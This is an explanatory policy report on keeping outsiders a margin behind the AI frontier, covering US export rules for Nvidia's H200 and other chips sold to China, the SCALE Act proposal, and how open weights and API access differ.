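# Access policies that keep outsiders a set margin behind the AI frontier: chips, model weights and APIs

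## What access behind the frontier means

The frontier is the most capable AI chip or model at a given time, and a policy of access behind the frontier gives outsiders something older or weaker. Comparisons based on public test scores leave out models that a company has built but not released, so it matters whether the frontier includes them. For chips, the outsiders have mostly been China, a rival state, while for models they are usually the general public. A government may also allow its allies more than its rivals get but less than it keeps for itself.

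### Chips, weights and APIs

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of calculations at the same time, which suits it to both training and running AI models, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). To train a model, chips process an enormous body of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs improve. Running a model, or inference, means using those numbers, now fixed, to compute an answer to each request, so every additional user requires more computation. Processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor, usually limits running, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A country short of chips can therefore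 train fewer models and serve fewer people with the ones it has.

A chip generation is a family of chips that share one design. Nvidia, the American market leader, released the first chip of its Hopper generation, the H100, in 2022. The H200 followed in 2024, with the same processor but more and faster memory. The Blackwell generation came in 2025, and Nvidia reported in November 2026 that it had shipped systems of the next generation, Rubin. New generations used to arrive every two or three years and now arrive about once a year, so "one generation behind" is a shorter lag than it used to be.

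The H200 is the standard example of a chip sold behind the frontier. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, moved sales of the H200 and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Faster chips, including Blackwells, stayed under the presumption of denial. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives the TPP of 15,840 listed in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news comparison from December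 2025.

A model's weights are the values its parameters have after training. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its strongest models closed. Running a downloaded model also takes hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, on one's own hardware would take eight H200 chips, which would cost at least $256,000 before servers. Limits on chips therefore also limit what people can do with published weights.

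An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI has sold access to GPT-4 this way, so customers could query the model but not download it. A developer can use APIs to keep outsiders behind the frontier by offering one model to everyone and a stronger one, also without the option to download it, only to users it has vetted.

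A developer keeps more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has published. It can repair a hosted model for everyone, refuse a customer or close the service. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, once weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the existing copies, and the developer cannot make users install a fix. Published weights also make safeguards cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues also removed protections from a closed model, through an API that let customers retrain it. API access therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold, but the developer can close that route afterwards.

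Chips fall between APIs and open weights. A seller cannot take them back, and they work for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, think it likely that DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before tighter US controls took hold in 2023. But a government can stop the next shipment, and it can license chips to one country and not another. Open weights reach the public, allies and rival states on the same day, so a margin for weights has to be a delay or a difference in strength that applies to all of them.

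### Margin, lag and reference point

The margin is the gap that a policy sets between the frontier and what outsiders may have. The lag is the actual gap, in months unless stated otherwise. The two often differ. The lag can be larger than the margin if the chips a policy allows don't arrive. Six months after the H200 rule took effect, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By November, approvals were much larger, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), but approved chips are not necessarily delivered. Smuggling or a good domestic product can instead leave the recipient closer to the frontier than the policy intended.

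Some lags behind the frontier arise without any authority choosing them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. That gap comes from the separate decisions of many companies in several countries.

Catch-up means that the lag shrinks over time. A follower can improve fast without catching up if the leader improves just as fast. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, even if it kept to a roadmap that doubles performance with each of the next two generations. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, that Huawei had since brought its next chips forward by several quarters. The estimate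 may therefore now be somewhat too pessimistic about Huawei.

A margin also needs a reference point. Policymakers can measure it from the supplier's best product, the recipient's own best product, or what outsiders can already get, and the H200 sale looks quite different depending on which they choose.

| Reference point | Compared with | H200 in December 2025 | H200 in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
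| Supplier's best | Nvidia's newest generation | One generation behind (Blackwell) | Two generations behind (Rubin) |
| Recipient's best | The best Chinese-made chip | Ahead of anything China could make; about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C | Disputed: one Chinese maker reports beating it on some measures |
| Already available to the recipient | The best Nvidia chip that Washington had let China buy | More than six times the processing power of that chip, the H20 | Level, since Washington now licenses the H200 itself |

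The 32% figure is from the Institute for Progress, and the comparison with the H20 is from the Council on Foreign Relations. The dispute in the second row arose when the Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX published results in which its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected metrics, which Digitimes' *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) covered in November. The benchmarks are the company's own, and they don't show how many of the chips it can produce. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who want the United States to peg its exports to the quality of Chinese chips, would therefore count only chips that China makes in commercial quantities, because otherwise a single impressive prototype could raise the export ceiling.

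For open weights, the third reference point, what the public already has, can change the assessment. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, other leading open-weight models of the time, performed comparably, so on that test the release gave the public little new capability.

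### Months, generations and ratios

People state the gap in months, in generations or as a ratio, and these units do not convert at a steady rate. The Trump administration reportedly planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an early 2026 essay by Triolo, treats a lag of more than 18 months as one full generation. At Nvidia's present pace, 18 months is closer to one and a half generations.

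How much weaker a recipient's chips are at a given lag depends on how fast the frontier advances. If the performance of the best chip doubles every *d* months, a recipient who is *L* months behind has chips weaker by a factor of 2^(L/d). An 18-month lag is a factor of two when performance doubles every 18 months, and a factor of four when it doubles every nine. The performance ratio can therefore change while the lag stays the same. Epoch AI expected Huawei's lag in years to hold roughly steady while Nvidia's on-paper advantage per chip grew from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027.

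The ratio also depends on what it compares. Nvidia advertises Blackwell systems as thirty times better than the H200 at running models. The Institute for Progress estimated that, per dollar, the two are near parity on many such workloads and Blackwell is at most five times better. For training, it estimated that a Chinese laboratory with access to H200s could match an American supercomputer at around 50% extra cost. Those estimates date from December 2025, before the Rubin generation shipped, and assume developers make little use of Blackwell's four-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

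Because a buyer can make up for weaker chips with more of them, some analysts measure aggregate compute, the combined processing power of all the AI chips that a country or company can use. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage over China on this measure at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. A policy to maintain a margin in aggregate compute has to limit the number of chips as well as their quality. The January rule loosely limits the number by capping shipments of a chip to China at half of that chip's shipments to customers in the United States.

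### Neighboring policies

To keep outsiders a fixed margin behind the frontier, a policy must allow them better products as the frontier advances. One way to do this is a rolling threshold, a limit that officials revise on a schedule. If the threshold is frozen instead, the gap widens with every advance. Triolo gives an example of a frozen threshold from October 2022, when the Biden administration gave up the older "sliding scale" of staying a generation or two ahead and sought the largest lead it could keep. Its rules defined advanced logic chips as those made at 16 or 14 nanometers, although the leading companies had already reached 7 and 5 (smaller numbers mean denser and newer manufacturing). By the time of the H200 debate, that chip had nine times the processing power that the general US thresholds permitted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

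The H200 policy mixes the two. Officials defend it as a margin, describing the chips as some 18 months old, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote fixed numbers into the rule and covered only chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Unless officials revise it, the margin will grow with each new Nvidia generation.

A total ban does not keep outsiders a set distance behind the frontier, because it withholds old products as well as new ones. Many measures that people call bans are frozen thresholds, because chips below the limit remain on sale. A one-off safety delay, such as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, applies to a single model and leaves the timing of the next one open. Such a delay can end when the model passes a test instead of on a set date. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers tie each open-weight release to concrete safety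 criteria and withhold a model until it meets them, however long that takes.

### Aims and positions

Supporters have several goals for these policies. One is to preserve a lead over a rival state. Another is to earn revenue and keep foreign developers dependent on the supplier's technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, as White House AI czar, made that case for selling China less advanced chips. Kessler said the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement. A third goal is to give society time to prepare, for instance by repairing software before attackers get the tools to exploit it. This period, between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, is called the adaptation buffer.

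The choice of reference point tends to depend on the aim. Someone who wants to preserve a lead looks at the supplier's best chip or at total compute. A seller has to look at the recipient's best domestic chip, because few customers will pay for an import that is worse. Defenders look at what attackers can already download.

Some people would sell older chips to a rival state. Others accept sales in principle but want a wider gap or a cap on total compute. For models, some would publish weights only after a delay, and some would keep the strongest models behind an API and admit vetted users first. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favor closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, favor open ones. Some people oppose any set margin because they would give outsiders the best technology available,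 and others because they would not sell a rival even last generation's chips.

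## The case for selling older chips to a rival

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" AI chip. He meant the H20, a weakened Hopper that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the US export limits. He said Washington wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would go on buying. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* also quotes his hope that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

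### The argument and its premises

David Sacks, as White House AI czar, made the same case in terms of market share. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reported that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take customers from Huawei. In remarks that The Daily Wire carried, he argued that the way to win a technology race is to have the most developers building on your products. But he opposed selling China the newest chips because he thought they would give it too much of an advantage.

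Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, focused on which chips developers use. According to Fortune (2025), he said in October 2025 that it was a mistake not to have Chinese researchers build AI on American technology, and complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. In an April 2026 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out first on Huawei's chips. Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any maker's chips, and asked why that should change. Huang replied that DeepSeek might optimize its models for Huawei's designs, which would put American chips at a disadvantage. So he was claiming that models will run best on the chips their developers use first, even if they can still run on others.

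The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for these sales. According to its paper *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, chipmaking has such high initial costs that the company with the largest market can spend the most on its next generation of chips. Sales to China give American companies that scale and deny it to Chinese ones. ITIF admits that export policy cannot keep China dependent forever and aims only to prolong that dependence.

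Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Sales to China bring American chipmakers money for research that they would otherwise do less of.
2. Chinese developers who use American chips write software for them. If they moved to Huawei's chips, they would improve Huawei's software instead.
3. A Chinese company that buys an American chip buys fewer from Huawei, which needs a large home market to lower its costs and compete abroad.
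4. The chips are old enough that they help China's AI developers and armed forces less than the sales help the United States.
5. Beijing lets its companies buy them.

ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* gives the second and third premises as standard arguments for selling, and names CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as the software that would keep developers from leaving. Supporters hardly mention the fifth premise in their statements, although the rest of the argument depends on it.

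The first premise looks weak for Nvidia, which can pay for its research several times over without China. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, it reported revenue of $96.2 billion, operating expenses, which include research, of $8.2 billion, and operating income of $64 billion. Huang had estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, but the same summary describes cloud companies as sold out and supply as short. When every chip has a buyer, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to somebody else. The premise may hold better for smaller chipmakers, or for a year when demand falls.

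The third and fourth premises are in tension. Chinese companies will choose an American chip over Huawei's only if it is better, but a better chip is also more useful to the Chinese laboratories that Washington wants to keep behind. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) insisted in a letter to the Commerce Department that the H20 should be compared with chips available in China at scale, which it far surpassed, and opposed selling it for that reason. Lutnick started from the same comparison but concluded that the United States should sell, since nobody becomes dependent on an inferior import. The dispute is over whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to China's total, which depends on how many chips Huawei could make and sell anyway.

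Supporters also disagree about how to set the margin. Lutnick would measure it from the recipient's best product. ITIF would measure it from the supplier's best, by making Chinese customers wait 6 or 12 months after a new chip's release before they could order it. If Huawei stalled, Washington would have no reason to offer anything better under Lutnick's approach, but ITIF's would still allow sales of each new Nvidia generation after the wait. Nobody would have to revise ITIF's limit, because it moves with each release. With a new generation every year, a 12-month wait would keep Chinese buyers about one generation behind.

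### From the H20 to the H200

The administration had blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. In August it announced that the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Late that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had not published a regulation setting out this arrangement, according to Fortune (2025). ITIF favors sales but wants the government to stop asking for a share and raise money through ordinary taxes instead.

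Beijing did not welcome the offer. OODA Loop, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had angered senior Chinese leaders, some of whom called it insulting, and that China then pushed harder to replace foreign chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, which attributes the low sales to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The H20 had met Washington's conditions for export but sold poorly, which left open whether a better chip would sell.

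On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. The table gives each chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the eight-bit speed in the maker's published specifications multiplied by eight. It also gives memory bandwidth. The January 2026 rule limits both.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits (21,000 and 6,500)? |
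|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,980 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Processing power matters most for training, so moving from the H20 to the H200 mainly added training ability. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is 2.3 times as powerful as the H200. Five months after Lutnick promised China the fourth-best chip, the administration had moved up to one that only the Blackwell chips clearly outperform.

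### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It reviews an application case by case only if the chip and the sale meet a series of conditions.

The chip must fall below both limits in the table and must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The limits sit just above AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names with the H200 as an example, so officials probably drew them to fit those two products. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the limits as a proxy for a chip's ability to train advanced models.

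The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes still face a presumption of denial, as do exports to data centers that Chinese companies run abroad. Chips bound for China must also pass through the United States, although the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch there to confirm that the chips perform as the seller states. The government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, which is a firmer basis for collecting money than the 15% share of H20 sales.

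A third group of conditions protects American buyers. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from US customers. Total shipments of a product to China since its launch are also capped at half of what American customers have received. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would therefore have a cap of zero.

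The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could still acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalents under the cap, more than twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce that year. The cap will rise little because American customers are moving on to newer chips.

Finally, the seller must confirm that the chips will not go to military or intelligence users. It must also collect the buyer's description of how it screens its own clients, and a list of any remote users from China and six other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application.

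Kessler, who oversees the bureau, said when it issued the rule that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Yet the rule contains no schedule for revising its limits and doesn't mention the 18-month figure. If the H200 was 18 months behind in December 2025, it is 30 months behind a year later. Sellers have reason to dislike this, because a chip that stays the same while Chinese chips improve will eventually lose the customers it was supposed to hold. Those who want a wider lead worry instead that the limits will be loosened. CNAS points out that the administration can change the rule at any time and approve chips above the threshold, so the limits describe current policy more than they constrain it.

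### The charge of incoherence

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire calls the rule strategically incoherent because he thinks it acknowledges that the exports are a grave security risk and then creates a way to permit them. The conditions would block most or all sales if they were applied faithfully. Chipmakers could hardly certify that production for China takes nothing from American buyers when the whole industry is short of high-bandwidth memory. They also couldn't credibly vouch for the most likely customers, cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented ties to China's military and security services. If the conditions were applied loosely, they would address none of the concerns behind the controls, since the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a company knowingly filed a false certificate.

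The department's own reasons are brief. In the rule's preamble, it cites the need to maintain American technological superiority and presents the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. Kessler's appeal to the American technology ecosystem resembles Sacks's argument.

McGuire's dilemma is strongest against the conditions on what buyers do after delivery. It is weaker against the performance limits and the volume cap, which a government could enforce while still allowing sales, because a laboratory can measure a chip and an exporter can count units. A loose reading of the rule would therefore keep some limits. McGuire objects that the cap is too high. He estimates that it would allow about a million H200s, which would raise the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on domestic chips alone. He also fears the precedent,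 because the same formula applied to Blackwell chips in 2027 could allow the sale of 2.5 million and raise the computing power installed that year by more than 1,000%.

The rule also fits the dependence argument badly, a point McGuire does not discuss. None of its conditions depends on whether a sale takes a customer from Huawei. American orders are filled before Chinese ones, and the policy changed direction twice in 2025, so a Chinese company would be unwise to drop its domestic supplier. ITIF complained in the H20 period that the industry had no predictable policy to plan around, and ITIF's fixed waiting period would give Chinese customers a firmer promise than case-by-case review does.

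### Licenses, orders and deliveries

The US government granted licenses long before many chips were delivered. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but none had received a delivery. The full scale of the approvals became public on November 19, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved total is about a quarter of the request and close to CNAS's estimate of what the cap allowed, although it includes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

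Critics objected more to the buyers than to the number of chips. The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). McGuire told Reuters that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies and questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. That share is correct for approvals but not for deliveries, since the entries in the released records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after they had their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved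 Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The Commerce Department answered that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. This licensing record supports the second half of McGuire's dilemma. It also departs from the supporters' proposals, because ITIF would bar sales to any company on the Pentagon's list.

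Beijing then limited sales more tightly than Washington did. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Washington's rule discourages Chinese companies from using the chips in data centers abroad, so chips that Beijing keeps off the mainland have few lawful destinations beyond Hong Kong.

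By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people Reuters quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Smaller quantities arrived through intermediaries, and an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

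Beijing's instructions weaken the dependence argument. They let Chinese laboratories use American chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest, but reserve the business of running models for Huawei and other Chinese makers. Under those rules, the offer of older chips can help China's developers without taking much of Huawei's home market. The price of the servers shows that Chinese companies want the H200, so the premise that failed is the fifth, Beijing's consent.

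Nvidia's reported sales were modest. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The $2.4 billion is about 2% of the $108 billion that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. It would buy about 75,000 H200s at roughly $32,000 each, the price used in the eight-chip estimate for running DeepSeek v3. That is less than a tenth of the number approved. It is also far fewer than the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $19 billion, unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of those as sales or they came from other sellers, so the size of the stockpile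 is less certain than the revenue.

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export limits, has drawn much larger orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, at a combined list price above $35 billion, Reuters reported in October 2026. Beijing could still obstruct these orders, as it did the H200. If it lets them through, they will be better evidence for the dependence argument than anything the January rule has produced, because the buyers chose Nvidia's cards when domestic chips were available.

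## The case for a wider lead in chips

In a speech on September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Schneider and Zhang (2022) quote the speech in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an interview with Wolf, a lawyer and former export-control official, days after the Commerce Department had turned the policy into rules on chips.

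Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier" because progress in it speeds up progress in many other fields. Wolf explained that after the Cold War, governments had mostly controlled goods with an identifiable tie to weapons, such as a component that resists radiation or works on a military radar frequency. Controlling AI chips departed from this practice because they have no such feature, and Wolf accepted that buyers use the newly controlled goods overwhelmingly for commercial purposes. Officials justified the controls on the grounds that modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips, which depend on certain machines, software and specialists.

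The best reason for wanting a wider lead in chips than in weapon parts is that a buyer can make up for older chips with more of them. Thousands of older chips linked together can train a modern model, whereas ten inaccurate missiles do not add up to an accurate one. Phillips-Robins and Tan noted in April 2026 that many of the largest AI supercomputers still ran on H200s. The seller also cannot foresee how the chips will be used. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Wolf, gave the example of a supercomputer that runs climate models and could equally run ballistic tests.

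Sullivan's conclusion goes further than this reasoning supports. If the danger lies in large numbers of older chips, widening the lead by another generation only makes the buyer order more of them, so a government would have to limit the total as well. A lead "as large as possible" also has no stopping point, so officials cannot use it to judge when a further restriction would do more harm than good. In practice, the Biden administration set a fixed limit on chip performance, lowered it in steps, and kept tightening restrictions on chipmaking machines to keep China from producing rival chips.

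### Measuring from China's own chips

Later advocates of a wider lead have accepted some sales but disputed what the limit should be measured against. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) sent Lutnick a counterproposal signed by its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar. Moolenaar shared the goal of keeping China dependent on American hardware, but objected to setting the limit relative to America's products, as in offering China the fourth-best chip or one with half the power of the best. Under such a limit, the chips China can buy improve whenever American chips do, however slowly Chinese chips improve. He wanted to sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best it could make at a commercially relevant scale.

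He called this a rolling technical threshold. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess what Chinese factories could produce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would set limits on four measures it already used: TPP, performance density (processing power relative to chip area), interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data) and memory bandwidth.

Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total compute, domestic and imported, at 10% of America's. He cited the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, a year in which American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips. That is 1.4% by count. China's share of installed compute was much larger, probably because it had been importing American chips for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that America's compute exceeds China's by a ratio of between 9 to 1 and 12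 to 1, which puts China at 8% to 11% of the American total. A 10% cap may therefore leave no room for chip sales to China.

Phillips-Robins and Tan take the administration's decision to sell as given and propose a looser version. Under it, American companies could sell chips that match the best widely available Chinese ones until the American advantage in total compute fell to about 8 or 9 to 1. They consider the January 2026 rule too generous because they think its cap, half of American shipments, could allow sales of as many as 2 million H200s, more than double CNAS's estimate for the same cap.

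Phillips-Robins and Tan also found a weakness in Moolenaar's plan. American spy agencies are not set up to gather this kind of commercial intelligence, and a yearly figure magnifies any error because the government would use it to approve or block a whole year's orders. Chips sold because of an error would stay in use long after officials had corrected the estimate. Phillips-Robins and Tan think such errors are unavoidable, so they ask policymakers to decide which kind they fear more. They recommend a stricter ratio if the greater danger is underestimating China, and a looser one if it is losing harmless sales.

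### The SCALE Act

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned his letter into a bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence 180 days to publish measures of Chinese AI hardware. The commerce secretary would set the first export limit within a year and revise it at least annually.

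The secretary could set the limit for a single chip at up to 110% of the performance of the most capable Chinese-made chip. The department would refuse every license above the limit but would not have to approve sales below it, so exporters would know only which chips they could not sell.

A Chinese chip would raise the limit only if factories in China made it in sustained production, in volumes that could meet at least 25% of yearly demand for AI hardware from all "entities of concern". These are companies based in, or more than 10% owned from, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any similar country that the secretary of state adds. A Huawei design that a foreign company manufactured would not count. The volume requirement addresses the worry that a single prototype could raise the limit, but it applies to each chip model separately. If five Chinese models met all of this demand in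 equal shares, each would supply 20% and none would qualify.

If no chip qualified, the department would have to refuse these buyers all exports of AI hardware and all remote access to it. American companies could then sell China no AI hardware or remote access to it when China's own chip industry was weakest and demand for American chips was highest.

The limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the secretary told Congress in writing that a specific national security threat required it. This would give exporters some protection from sudden tightening, and a bad year at Huawei would not by itself lower the limit. The draft is unclear about what happens when a chip that qualified one year drops below 25% the next, since one clause would preserve the old limit and another would require a total refusal.

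The bill also caps the total AI hardware available to entities of concern at 5% of the amount in the United States, half the level in Moolenaar's letter. Officials would presume denial of any license that would push the total above the cap. The total includes chips that entities of concern rent abroad. The American figure counts only hardware that is physically in the country for use there, so it excludes American companies' data centers overseas. Both choices raise the measured share.

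### The H200 and the 910C under the bill

Huawei's Ascend 910C was China's best chip when Moolenaar introduced the bill. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. That gives the 910C a TPP of about 12,000 (15,840 divided by 1.32) and a bandwidth of about 3,200 gigabytes a second (4,800 divided by 1.5). The 110% limits would then be a TPP of 13,200 and a bandwidth of 3,520 gigabytes a second.

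| Chip | TPP | As a share of the 910C | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | As a share of the 910C | Within 110%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 20% | 4,000 | 125% | On TPP only |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 132% | 4,800 | 150% | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 174% | 6,000 | 188% | No |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 300% | 8,000 | 250% | No |

The H200 exceeds the processing limit by 20% and the bandwidth limit by 36%, so the department would have to refuse it. The H20 is far below the limit on processing power but 14% above it on memory bandwidth, and the draft does not specify whether a chip must meet every limit. If it must, the bill would bar even the H20, the weakened chip that Lutnick called the fourth best.

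All this assumes that the 910C meets the 25% test, which is doubtful. Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2025 range from 200,000 (the Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). By April 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. If demand is those orders plus everything Huawei makes, Huawei supplies 9% of it on the low estimate (0.2 of 2.2 million chips) and 29% on the high one (0.8 of 2.8 million). But an H200 has 1.32 times the processing power of a 910C, and adjusting for that lowers the high figure to 23% (0.8 of 3.44 million 910C equivalents). Even this overstates Huawei's share, since it treats every Ascend as a 910C and leaves out demand for other foreign chips. The 910C would probably fail the test, and the department would then have to refuse every license.

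The 5% cap makes sales even less likely. By the estimate above, China already has 8% to 11% of American compute, not counting rented chips. Even if China added no compute, the United States would have to expand its own by 67% to 122% to bring the share down to 5%. Officials would be unlikely to agree if an exporter argued that a sale cannot "cause" a breach that has already happened, because that reading would make the cap useless as soon as China passed it.

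The table below compares the proposals. The last column assumes that American compute stays constant and that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

| Proposal | Best chip China could buy | Cap on China's compute, as a share of America's | How much China's compute could grow under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar's letter | Marginally better than China's best chip made at scale | 10% | 0 to 20% |
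| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Equal to China's best widely available chip | 11% to 12.5% | 0 to 50% |
| SCALE Act | Up to 110% of China's best chip that meets the 25% test | 5% | Not at all |

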